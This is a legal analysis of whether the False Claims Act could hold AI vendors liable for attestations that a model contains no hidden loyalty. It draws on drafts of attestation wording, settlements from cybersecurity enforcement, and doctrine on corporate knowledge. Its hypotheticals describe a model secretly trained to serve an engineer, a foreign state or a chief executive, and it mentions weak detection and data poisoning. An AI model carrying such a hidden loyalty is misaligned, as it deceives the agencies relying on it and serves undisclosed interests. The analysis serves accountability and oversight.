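A vendor that can't be sure a statement is true will usually want to weaken it by calling it a belief, claiming less, or adding "to our knowledge". Each option changes what the government would have to prove.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker who doesn't hold the stated opinion has misstated a fact about their own mind, and an opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer.

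The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly in *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), an FCA case about doctors who certified that hospice patients were terminally ill. A reasonable disagreement between medical experts did not, on its own, make a certification false. A certification could be false if the doctor didn't believe it, hadn't looked at the patient's condition, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable doctor could reach.

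On that approach, "we believe this model has no hidden loyalty" would be false if the signer believed the opposite, and it would probably mislead if nobody had tested the model. The statement wouldn't be false just because two competent auditors read an ambiguous result differently. The government might do better in the Third Circuit, which declined to require objective falsity in another hospice case, *United States v. Care Alternatives* (2020).

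Half-truths are easier to judge. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a job applicant whose résumé lists earlier jobs and then "retirement", without disclosing that the retirement was a prison term for bank fraud. Similarly, if a vendor commissions seven audits, one of which finds signs of a loyalty, and writes only that six audits found none, the government would have a good argument that the statement is misleading even though every word is accurate.

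Adding "to our knowledge" makes a certification a statement about what the vendor knows, so a hidden loyalty in the model makes it untrue only if the vendor knew about it. This qualifier matters less under the FCA than in contract law. An innocent vendor lacks scienter, so it wouldn't be liable under the FCA even for an unqualified statement. In contract law, breaking an unqualified promise usually gives the buyer a remedy even if nobody at the vendor knew anything was wrong.

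A "to our knowledge" qualifier can also block one kind of FCA case. The government can argue that a vendor recklessly disregarded the truth if it signed a false, unqualified statement without checking. With the qualifier, the statement may be literally true even if the vendor never checked. Adding "after reasonable inquiry" largely fixes this problem, because the vendor then also asserts that it checked, and whether it did is a question of fact.

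### Four draft attestations

The four drafts below run from the strongest claim about the model's behaviour to the weakest.

The claim **"This model contains no hidden loyalty"** is false if the model has any hidden loyalty, including one that an outsider planted through public data. The contract would need to define "hidden loyalty" carefully. For example, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a case mentioned in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. xAI said that the behaviour was unintended, so whether it counts as a loyalty depends on whether the definition requires intent.

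Current detection methods are too weak for an honest vendor to sign this as a statement of what it knows. The vendor could sign it as a guarantee and accept the cost if it turns out to be wrong. The buyer would gain a contractual remedy but learn very little about the model, and a careless vendor might sign more readily than a careful one.

**"To our knowledge after reasonable inquiry, this model contains no hidden loyalty."** This is false if the people whose knowledge counts knew of a loyalty, or if the vendor made no reasonable inquiry. An honest vendor could sign it if the contract specified whose knowledge counts and what inquiry is required. The contract could list the people by role, such as the chief executive and the heads of training, data and security. It could define the inquiry as, for example, a review of the training data, an audit with access to the weights, and interviews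 with the staff who ran the final stages of training. Without a definition, the parties would argue over whether an audit that misses 42 percent of hidden behaviours is "reasonable". The buyer learns that the listed people deny knowing of a loyalty and that someone looked for one.

**"We followed these controls when we trained this model."** The listed controls might require that two people approve every change to the training data, that the company log all access to the weights, and that an independent team test the model before release. They could also include a check that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, in which staff plant known bad samples to see whether the data filters still catch them. Skipping one control makes the statement false even if the model is sound, much as the asphalt companies' test results were allegedly false whether or not the roads were sound. An honest vendor could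 sign if it kept good logs and could list its exceptions.

This draft gives the buyer some idea of how hard it would have been for one insider to act alone. It protects much less against the people in charge of the controls, because a chief executive may be able to find two employees who will approve a change when told to.

**"These records are complete and match this model."** An agency that has the model file can check the match itself by comparing fingerprints. An agency that only rents access would need an outside assessor to check it. Completeness is harder to check, and the statement is false if the vendor left out a dataset, a training run or a late modification. A vendor could honestly sign only if it decided before training what to record and then recorded it, so many existing models might not qualify. A reseller couldn't honestly sign this draft or the one about controls on its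 own authority, because only the developer has the facts.

Although this draft makes no claim about behaviour, it may be the most useful of the four. If detection improves in the third year of a contract, the agency can search the old records with the new methods. A guilty insider must also either leave evidence in the records, where an auditor may find it, or remove it and make the statement false in a way that a backup copy or a colleague could later expose. The draft does little about unrecognised poison in public data, since the records could be complete and still contain it.

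### Does careful wording remove all liability?

Lawyers could soften an attestation until little in it could be false. For example, a vendor could have a sales manager who has never met the training staff sign the sentence "The undersigned has no actual knowledge of any hidden loyalty." The sentence would be true. The FCA counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that rule concerns the state of mind behind a false statement and doesn't make a true one false. The government would have to argue that the sentence was a half-truth because it implied that the signer was in a position to know, and a court might not agree.

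The table shows whether each of the four draft statements is false under each of the three versions of the hypothetical contract, assuming that the chief executive ordered the training in version C. It does not cover the other elements of an FCA case.

| Draft | A: one engineer acted alone | B: senior people knew, including the signer | C: loyal to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden loyalty | False | False | False |
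| To our knowledge after reasonable inquiry | True, if the engineer is not on the list of people and the inquiry was reasonable | False | False, if the chief executive is on the list |
| We followed these controls | False if the engineer evaded one | False if they evaded one | May be true |
| Records are complete and match | False if the engineer hid the change | False if they hid the change | False if staff hid the change |

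Careful wording mostly protects people who don't know about the loyalty. That is reasonable if they made a real effort to find out, but a problem if they arranged not to know. It helps people who do know much less. In version B, the signer would be lying by signing either of the first two drafts. The conspirators could sign the other two truthfully only if they obeyed every control and preserved the evidence against themselves.

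Vendors' best option would be to avoid the subject, and current contracts allow it. An agency could prevent this by writing the attestation itself and treating a refusal to sign as a reason to ask more questions. It would do best to combine the second and fourth drafts and add the chief executive to the list of people whose knowledge counts. The draft about controls is a useful addition to that attestation but a poor substitute for it, because it could be entirely true even in version C.

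## What has cybersecurity enforcement under the False Claims Act caught?

Current contracts don't ask vendors to attest that a model has no hidden loyalty, so the government's record of cybersecurity enforcement is the nearest guide to how it would treat such an attestation. Contractors have long had to promise that they protect government data, and an agency can't easily check that from outside. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the FCA against companies and universities that, it alleges, broke those promises and billed the government anyway. In many of the cases, someone inside the organisation had already noticed the neglect. None of the settlements involved deliberate sabotage of a product or the training of an AI model.

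### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. It applies the existing FCA to cybersecurity and created no new offence. The Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* lists as targets contractors and grant recipients that knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity products or services, knowingly misrepresent their own security practices, or knowingly violate duties to monitor and report breaches. Monaco said that companies had too often hidden breaches because they mistakenly believed this was less risky than reporting them.

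Only two cybersecurity cases under the FCA were public before then, according to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*. They were against Cisco and the rocket maker Aerojet. The second Trump administration moved resources away from other Biden-era priorities but kept cybersecurity enforcement, according to Hogan Lovells (2026). It has mostly dropped the Initiative's name, however. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reported in March that the Justice Department no longer refers to the Initiative, although law firms still do. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) described it as active in September.

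In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the department reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million. Recoveries from cybersecurity settlements had more than tripled in each of the past two years, according to the blog Data Protection Report. The $52 million was less than 1 percent of the year's FCA total of $6.8 billion, most of which came from health care. The total also includes large judgments that defendants are appealing, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

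Mayer Brown counts 15 settlements since 2021, while Hogan Lovells counts 16 by the end of 2025, worth over $80 million. Four more between June and November 2026 added about $20.5 million, bringing the total to more than $100 million in five years, and the Justice Department may have reached others. The vendor in the hypothetical contract would alone owe roughly as much as that total if a court treated the whole price as lost.

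### False statements about a contractor's own systems

Many of these cases concern NIST SP 800-171, a set of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for organisations holding sensitive government information. The Pentagon has applied it to contractors since 2017. Contractors assess themselves against the controls and report a score between -203 and 110.

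LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provided logistics and inventory services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Pentagon assessors gave it -170 in February 2024. The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor*. A 280-point gap is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The government also alleged that LOGZONE knowingly billed the Navy without all the controls in place until March 2025, more than a year after the assessment, when it presumably no longer believed its own score was accurate. The case arose from the government's own assessment, with no whistleblower involved, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

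MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 when its real score was -142. It corrected the score only after the government subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. A false score may start as carelessness, but it becomes much harder to defend once the company learns the correct score and doesn't report it. The same would apply to an AI vendor that attested that its model was free of tampering, later found signs of tampering and kept sending invoices.

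Georgia Tech's research arm reported a cybersecurity score of 98. The government alleged that this score described a fictitious "virtual" environment rather than the systems used for the work, and that the university had failed to install anti-virus tools in a lab that did cyber-defence research. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. An AI vendor would do something similar if it audited one copy of a model and reported the result as if it applied to the copy the agency uses.

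ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace companies, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The settlement was the largest of the year and didn't depend on a score. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports two of the alleged gaps: ILC stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards, and it failed to write and update the required security plan for each system. The government alleged that ILC knew it wasn't complying. The whistleblower was Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, whose job would normally have included knowing whether those plans existed. He will receive $2.35 million.

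*ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) calls the companies' $13 million settlement the largest in a series of cybersecurity settlements over the past two years. Hill Associates, an IT contractor, paid almost $15 million in 2025, but its settlement covered several kinds of FCA claim.

Later in November, Johnson Controls, which supplies heating, ventilation and other building systems, agreed to pay $5 million. Its contracts with NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice required it to protect government information. According to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, the government alleged that the company couldn't properly control access to that information because it didn't know enough about its own systems, and that its plans for fixing weaknesses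 were incomplete. Two whistleblowers had sued, and one, former employee Kelly Vance, will receive $850,000.

The FCA counts reckless disregard as knowledge, so a company's ignorance doesn't rule out an accusation of knowing fraud. A company that promises to control access to systems it doesn't understand may be reckless about whether the promise is true. The same may apply to an AI developer that promises to control access to its training data but can't say who is able to change it.

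Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518 to settle alleged false claims concerning a single network that didn't meet the NIST standard between April 2020 and December 2023. The case came from Rachel Tenney, a former employee, who will receive $375,823. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) names no manager who knew about the problem and describes no warning. The settlement shows that a large company will pay millions over one network, but it reveals little about how much evidence the government had that Honeywell knew.

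Aerojet's case, which it settled for $9 million soon after the Initiative began, was more directly about attestation. Its cybersecurity manager, Brian Markus, refused to confirm that the company's program met federal rules and reported the matter to its ethics hotline. Aerojet dismissed him later that year, according to his complaint. The Record's *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million* describes another allegation in the complaint, that Aerojet told the government it had certain security equipment when the equipment was still in a box. That statement might be literally true, but any buyer would take it to mean that the equipment was in use.

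### Who has had to pay

Liability under these cases has extended beyond the company that signed the contract. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining firm, sold parts to defence contractors and allegedly failed to protect technical drawings of those parts. The government said the firm had *caused* the submission of false claims, and the firm agreed in December 2025 to pay $421,234. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* alleges that the firm knew the security requirement covered suppliers as well as prime contractors. O'Melveny described the same risk for AI developers whose models reach the Pentagon through a contractor.

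Owners can be liable too. Aero Turbine, which services aircraft for the Air Force, and its controlling investor, the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners, together paid $1.75 million in July 2025. A Gallant employee had allegedly directed Aero Turbine to give a software company in Egypt access to controlled Air Force information. The firms reported the problems themselves and identified the people responsible. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* estimates that they paid about 1.5 times the government's loss, while settlements typically come to about double the loss.

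Selling a business doesn't end potential liability for earlier violations either. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing paid $8.4 million over Raytheon's internal DarkWeb development system, although Nightwing bought the business after the alleged violations. ILC Dover's parent, Ingersoll Rand, bought it in June 2024 and says that it learned of the problem after the purchase and had fixed it by October. Anyone who buys an AI company might therefore become liable for previous owners' statements about its models.

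In May 2020, Raytheon told some of the contractors it worked with that it believed the DarkWeb system didn't comply, and it later replaced the system. The government still alleged that every claim for work done on DarkWeb was false, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). Raytheon denied the allegations. Its warning to contractors may have weakened its position in one respect, because it is good evidence of what the company knew.

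### Products sold with known weaknesses

Because an AI model is a product a company sells, rather than a network it uses, the better precedents for a compromised model are two cases about products whose makers allegedly knew they were insecure.

James Glenn reported security flaws in Cisco's video-surveillance technology, but nobody acted on his warnings and he lost his job, according to whistleblower.law. He sued in 2011, and Cisco settled for $8.6 million in 2019, at least eight years after his first warning. Because whistleblowers file their complaints in secret, some customers may use a flawed product for years without learning that anyone has sued over it.

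The department announced a second product case in July 2025. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million. It had sold the machines to federal agencies from February 2016 to September 2023. According to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*, the whistleblower's complaint listed the Defense Department, NASA and the Justice Department among the buyers.

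The flaws were in two programs that ran on the machines, Local Run Manager and Universal Copy Service. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* gives their severity as 7.4 to 10, where 10 is the highest score on the usual scale. The flaws allegedly left genetic information open to unauthorised use or disclosure.

The whistleblower was Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who managed products already on the market. She sued in September 2023, after Illumina allegedly dismissed her for raising security concerns, according to Mondaq's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight DOJ's Enforcement Priorities*. The case settled in less than two years, much faster than Cisco's, but more than nine years after the first of the sales in question. Lenore received $1.9 million.

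The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* sets out four allegations:

- Illumina knowingly failed to build security into the design, development, installation and monitoring of its software.
- It didn't properly support the people and systems responsible for product security.
- It didn't adequately correct design features that created vulnerabilities.
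- It falsely stated that the software met standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization.

All but the last of these describe poor engineering rather than false statements. Yet Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025) quotes the settlement agreement as saying that the claims were false *because* Illumina had knowingly neglected security. If a court accepted that argument on its own, a vendor that knowingly sold a secretly loyal model might be liable even if it had signed nothing about loyalties. Courts might well reject it, because the theory the Supreme Court accepted in *Escobar* involved half-truths, and the government never had to show that Illumina's invoices contained any.

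The government could bring the case without a breach. The settlement agreement says that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees FCA enforcement, made the same point about cybersecurity cases generally in January 2026, saying that they are "not about data breaches" but are "premised on misrepresentations", according to Mayer Brown. On this view, if an agency discovered a hidden loyalty in a model, the government wouldn't have to wait for the model to act on it before bringing a case. A lack of harm could still reduce what the vendor owes. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* argues that it should affect whether the government can prove damages and how a court calculates them.

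Illumina denied the allegations. It paid $9.8 million to settle, nearly 2.3 times the $4.3 million that counted as restitution. Mintz suggests that the Justice Department may have considered the conduct particularly serious, since the usual multiple in a settlement is two.

Illumina's machines resemble a compromised model in that they could sequence DNA perfectly well and still be unsafe for the agencies that bought them. The comparison is weaker on intent. Presumably no one at Illumina wanted its software to be vulnerable, so employees could discuss the problem openly, rate its severity and ask for money to fix it. Those discussions would be valuable evidence in court, but people who install a loyalty in a model have every reason to avoid them.

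### Records, warnings and delay

Most of the settlements involved written requirements for the contractor. The NIST standard lists individual controls, such as having a security plan for a system, so an assessor can find a gap without investigating anyone's motives. Even Illumina, whose case concerned product quality, had allegedly claimed to meet published standards. There is no equivalent list of properties that a model free of hidden loyalties must have.

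Much of the evidence that companies knew about their security problems comes from warnings they received. Health Net Federal Services, which ran a military health program, allegedly failed to scan for vulnerabilities on time and ignored auditors' reports of risks. It paid more than $11 million in February 2025, though it denied the allegations. Cisco, Aerojet and Illumina each allegedly disregarded warnings from an employee who later sued. When a company ignores a warning, an ordinary security problem becomes evidence for an FCA case because the company can no longer claim it wasn't told.

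The table shows the time from the start of the alleged conduct to the settlement. Cisco's time is measured from the lawsuit instead, because Glenn's warnings came earlier.

| Company | Alleged conduct | Settlement | Years from start to settlement | How the government learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Before the 2011 lawsuit | 2019 | At least 8 | Whistleblower |
| Health Net | 2015 to 2018 | February 2025 | 9 to 10 | Government opened the case |
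| Raytheon and Nightwing | August 2015 to June 2021 | May 2025 | Nearly 10 | Whistleblower |
| Illumina | February 2016 to September 2023 | July 2025 | Over 9 | Former product director |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | January 2018 to February 2020 | July 2025 | Over 7 | The companies reported it |
| LOGZONE | May 2021 to March 2025 | June 2026 | 5 | Government assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace | April 2020 to December 2023 | September 2026 | Over 6 | Former employee |
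| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | 2018 to 2024 | November 2026 | About 8 | Former cybersecurity director |
| Johnson Controls | January 2018 to August 2025 | November 2026 | Nearly 9 | Two whistleblower suits |

Even the fastest case took longer than the hypothetical AI contract's three-year term. By the time the vendor paid, the agency would probably have replaced the model, perhaps more than once. The delay matters more for someone who plans to use the model's loyalty within a year or two than for a company that wants to keep selling to the government for decades.

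Hogan Lovells describes the government's theories about cybersecurity as largely untested in court. By early 2026 the Justice Department had filed its own complaint in only one whistleblower case, against Georgia Tech. The university asked the court to dismiss it, arguing among other things that the security rules didn't cover fundamental research, but the parties settled before the court ruled. The settlements are therefore good evidence of what the government is willing to allege and what contractors will pay to end a case, but weaker evidence of what a judge would decide, since even a company with a strong defence may prefer paying a few million dollars to years of litigation.

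Most of the payments are also small compared with the contracts. Georgia Tech paid $875,000, although the government alleged that it had entered into more than $1.6 billion in government contracts. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, and its whistleblower alleged that it had received over $100 million. The government argued that what it received from Georgia Tech was of "diminished or no value", but Hogan Lovells reads the low settlement as a sign that the government accepted it had received something of value. An AI vendor whose model worked could also argue that the government received something of value.

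### Sabotage and AI

The contractors in these settlements mostly failed to take security measures, such as installing a tool, writing a plan or fixing a flaw. The motive is easy to understand, because a company that skimps on security can keep the savings. None of the settlements involves an allegation that anyone weakened a product on purpose or made it serve a hidden interest. Aero Turbine's case comes closest, because someone allegedly chose to give the Egyptian company access, but the reported allegation is that the access was improper, not that anyone meant to betray the Air Force.

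A criminal case involves more active deception. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted a former senior manager of a government contractor for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform used by the Army. According to Mintz, the indictment accuses the manager of obstructing federal auditors and concealing the platform's failure to meet federal security controls. The case still concerns missing controls, not a product that someone had secretly altered.

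None of the settlements involves a dispute over how a company trained an AI model or what it claimed the model could do, though such a lawsuit could still be under seal. If a case over exaggerated AI claims appears, the Hill Associates settlement may be a useful precedent. The company allegedly billed agencies for specialised cybersecurity services without having passed the technical evaluation that its contract required. A vendor that charged for an AI service it hadn't qualified to provide would be in a similar position.

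A case over a hidden loyalty would be harder to build on these precedents. In version A of the hypothetical contract, only the engineer knows about the loyalty, so managers may have had no warning to ignore. In version B, several people know, but they are unlikely to email their concerns to the security team. In version C, an employee who noticed something wrong might report it to managers who answer to the chief executive.

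An AI case based on the draft attestations about controls and records would more closely resemble those the government has already settled. Suppose a vendor attests that two people approved every change to the training data, but the logs show that one engineer made 40 changes alone. A security employee or government assessor could document that discrepancy without finding the loyalty, just as the Pentagon's assessors didn't need to find a hacker in LOGZONE's systems.

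## Does a company "know" what a rogue employee did to its model?

If one engineer secretly trains a loyalty into a model, the official who signs the attestation may honestly believe it is true. The FCA penalises only those who make false claims "knowingly", so the vendor's liability depends on whose knowledge a court treats as the company's and on what the company did to find out the truth.

### What counts as knowing

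The Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) explains the three states of mind that satisfy the Act:

- *Actual knowledge* means that the defendant is aware the claim is false.
- *Deliberate ignorance* means that the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that it is false and intentionally avoids checking.
- *Reckless disregard* means that the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false and submits it anyway.

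The case concerned two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, which often had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they billed Medicare and Medicaid. Whistleblowers alleged that the chains reported higher prices than most cash customers paid. Safeway, for example, allegedly charged $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug in 94 percent of cash sales but reported prices as high as $108. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean their full retail prices, whatever the chains thought it meant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that scienter depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. An innocent reading that the defendant's lawyers think of later is therefore no defence.

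The same rule would apply to an attestation that a model contains no "undisclosed modification". If the signer knows of a hidden loyalty and thinks the phrase covers it, the fact that someone else might read the phrase more narrowly doesn't matter. A signer who honestly misunderstood the phrase would have a much better defence.

The decision is less clear about carelessness. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the Act also covers a defendant who wasn't conscious of a risk but should have been because it was so obvious. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) suggested that the word "conscious" could make the ruling better for defendants than early reports implied. This question matters most in version A of the hypothetical contract, because a company may run its training carelessly without anyone there thinking about the risk.

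Courts usually have to infer what a company believed from its documents. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit revived a case against a drug maker that had allegedly misreported its lowest prices. According to Gibson Dunn, the company had asked its regulator to change a rule so that it wouldn't have to add its discounts together. The regulator refused and allegedly issued guidance emphasising the requirement. This supported an inference that the company knew its prices might be false. An AI vendor could leave similar evidence if it asked an agency to delete the words "no undisclosed modification" from an attestation, the agency refused, and the vendor signed it anyway.

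### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

In law, *imputation* means treating an employee's knowledge as the employer's. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule for FCA cases, stated in *Grand Union Company v. United States of America* (1983), a company knows what an employee knows if the employee acts within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. The rule isn't limited to executives, since the employees in that case were supermarket cashiers who had apparently let a federal agent buy non-food items with food stamps.

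In version A, the engineer's job is to train models, so a court might find that the secret training fell within the scope of that job. It is much harder to show that the training benefited the employer, because making a model loyal to a foreign state gives the employer nothing and could ruin it.

Under an exception in the general law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, courts normally don't impute an agent's knowledge to the employer if the agent was acting against the employer and solely for the agent's own purposes or someone else's. Courts may still impute the knowledge to protect an outsider who dealt with the employer in good faith, and a government agency that bought the model could claim that protection. A court might accept that argument for a refund but hesitate to rely on it to impose treble damages.

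The engineer's resignation before the next invoice wouldn't help the company. In *United States v. Ridglea State Bank* (1966), the only bank employee who knew that certain loan documents were false had left before the banks claimed reimbursement from the government. The court explained that if an employee's knowledge otherwise counts as the employer's, it still counts after the employee leaves.

Not all courts require a benefit to the employer. Two employees of the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR) took kickbacks from a freight company, and the government sued KBR under the Anti-Kickback Act, which is separate from the False Claims Act. The trial court dismissed that claim, partly because the government hadn't sufficiently alleged that the employees were acting for KBR's benefit. The Fifth Circuit reversed in 2013, holding that a company can be liable for what employees do with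 apparent authority, which is authority that outsiders would reasonably think they had.

When the case returned four years later, the court also held, in *United States v. Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Southwick, 2017), that the Act's heavier penalty for knowing violations applies only if the employee had enough authority, responsibility or managerial status for the knowledge to count as the company's. Of the two employees, Robert Bennett met this test because he supervised the freight contract and reviewed its invoices, even though he wasn't high in the company. James Bennett did not meet it because he had no authority over the contract during the relevant period, although he had helped to award it and could sign for up to $250,000.

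If courts applied that test to AI contracts, an engineer's actual responsibilities would matter more than the job title. The lead engineer for the final stage of training would resemble Robert Bennett, unlike a junior engineer who used a colleague's password.

Courts have also disagreed about whether the employee who knows the facts must know about the attestation. *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (Shedd, 2003) concerned a subcontract at a nuclear site in South Carolina. An employee of the winning bidder had worked inside Westinghouse, helping to prepare sensitive documents about the project, before he helped his own firm bid. Westinghouse then passed on to the Energy Department the bidder's certification that it had no conflict of interest. There was no evidence that the Westinghouse official who submitted the certification knew of the conflict, or that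 the manager who presumably knew of the conflict had heard of the certification.

Westinghouse argued that one employee had to know both about the certification requirement and the facts that made the certification false, but the Fourth Circuit disagreed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004), the court held that it was enough for one employee to know those facts. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by having someone who didn't know them sign all its attestations.

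The D.C. Circuit seems to require more when the government relies on implied certification. The court wrote in its 2010 decision on Science Applications International Corporation that the defendant must know both that it broke a contractual duty and that the duty was material to payment. An engineer who had never read the government contract could claim not to know the duty was material, but the claim would be less believable if the engineer had worked hard to hide the loyalty from the buyer.

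A case about research fraud resembles version A more closely. A whistleblower alleged that a researcher in Duke University's Pulmonary Division had fabricated data, and argued in a brief published as *Thomas v Duke Whistleblower Case* (2018) that the court should treat the researcher's knowledge as the university's. Duke settled in 2019 for $112.5 million. Like a planted loyalty, fabricated data can come from one person whose colleagues suspect nothing. But impressive results help a university win grants, so it is easier to argue that a dishonest researcher benefited the employer than that a disloyal engineer did.

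The Supreme Court hasn't settled these disagreements. In 2015 a petitioner asked it to decide when a company "knows" something through employees other than the one who submitted the claim, according to a brief hosted by SCOTUSblog. The Court took the case but decided only a separate question about court secrecy.

### Adding together what different employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to realise that a statement is false. Under the *collective knowledge* theory, a court combines what different employees know and treats the company as knowing all of it.

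The best-known source of the theory is a criminal case against the Bank of New England. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time handing a teller several cheques that were each for less than that amount. Federal rules required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it reported none of these until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two former head tellers.

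In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), Judge Bownes, writing for the First Circuit, upheld the bank's conviction. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff, so a company can't plead innocence merely because no single employee knew all the relevant facts. The jury still had to find that the bank acted wilfully, which it could do if an employee had acted wilfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

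The D.C. Circuit refused to apply the theory to the FCA in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Tatel, 2010), a case about a contractor's undisclosed interests. In 1992 the company, known as SAIC, began advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was considering national standards for recycling slightly radioactive material and releasing it for general use. SAIC reviewed the research, estimated radiation doses and wrote a paper on the regulatory options. It signed a follow-on contract in 1999. Both contracts restricted outside work that might create a conflict of interest and required SAIC to disclose any conflict. SAIC repeatedly certified that it had none.

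Meanwhile, SAIC was working for companies with an interest in recycling. The Energy Department hired British Nuclear Fuels in 1997 to help clean up buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and British Nuclear hired SAIC as a subcontractor. Several SAIC employees acknowledged at trial that British Nuclear intended to sell recycled material from the site. In 1999 SAIC also analysed radiation doses and the costs and benefits of recycling for Bechtel Jacobs, another contractor there. The government alleged that an employee had pasted material from an NRC report into one for Bechtel Jacobs. An SAIC vice president, Gerald Motl, took part in the NRC work while he was an officer and board member of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. The government eventually alleged five undisclosed conflicts, according to a later trial-court opinion in *United States v. Science Applications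 International Corporation*.

The NRC learned of the problem when a member of the public raised it at an open meeting in October 1999. The agency questioned SAIC and ordered the company to stop work, and the two sides then ended the contract. The government later sued under the FCA. SAIC argued that it had reasonably believed there was no conflict, because the Energy Department's site was outside the NRC's licensing authority. After a four-week trial, the jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the court entered judgment for about $6.5 million.

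The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all SAIC's employees knew into one "collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit vacated the FCA verdict because of that instruction and ordered a new trial. It also found fault with the instruction on damages. Suppose one employee knew about the NRC contract, another knew about British Nuclear, and neither knew what the other was doing. The jury could still have decided that SAIC knew of a conflict nobody there had noticed, even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Judge Tatel objected that this would impose treble damages for what was essentially negligence, and he knew of no appeals court that had used the theory in an FCA case.

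SAIC could still be found liable at a new trial. The government could try to prove that particular employees knew about both the duties and the conflicts, and could also argue that SAIC's "systems and structure" showed recklessness or deliberate ignorance. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Rejects "Collective Knowledge" But Shines Spotlight on Processes* (2011) predicted that company systems and processes would be the next point of dispute in FCA cases.

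SAIC's case is a useful precedent for secret loyalties because the NRC had bought impartial advice. Its officials praised the work but didn't know whose interests SAIC might also be serving. An agency would have much the same complaint if its AI model secretly favoured the developer's friends.

### Versions A, B and C

Version B of the hypothetical contract is the simplest, because the official who signed the annual statement, whose job was to speak for the company, had actual knowledge of the loyalty. The company might argue that the conspirators had betrayed it, but their false statement helped it keep a $36 million contract, which makes it hard to say that the signer acted solely against the company.

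In version C, the chief executive is senior enough to satisfy KBR's test. If somebody else signed the statement in good faith, the Fourth Circuit's approach would still let the government rely on what the chief executive knew. The company's strongest argument would be that its chief executive misused the model for personal power, against shareholders' interests. That argument is weaker if the chief executive owns or dominates the company, because the two are then hardly separate. The monthly payments that the company collected also count against it.

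Proof may be the greater difficulty in version C. Suppose one employee collects documents praising the chief executive, a second trains the model on them, believing this is a branding exercise, and a third signs the attestation. Only the chief executive understands the whole plan, and nobody can find the messages that would prove it. The government would want to combine what the three employees knew, but the D.C. Circuit wouldn't allow that. The government would need other evidence of what the chief executive knew, or evidence that someone had deliberately kept the three apart.

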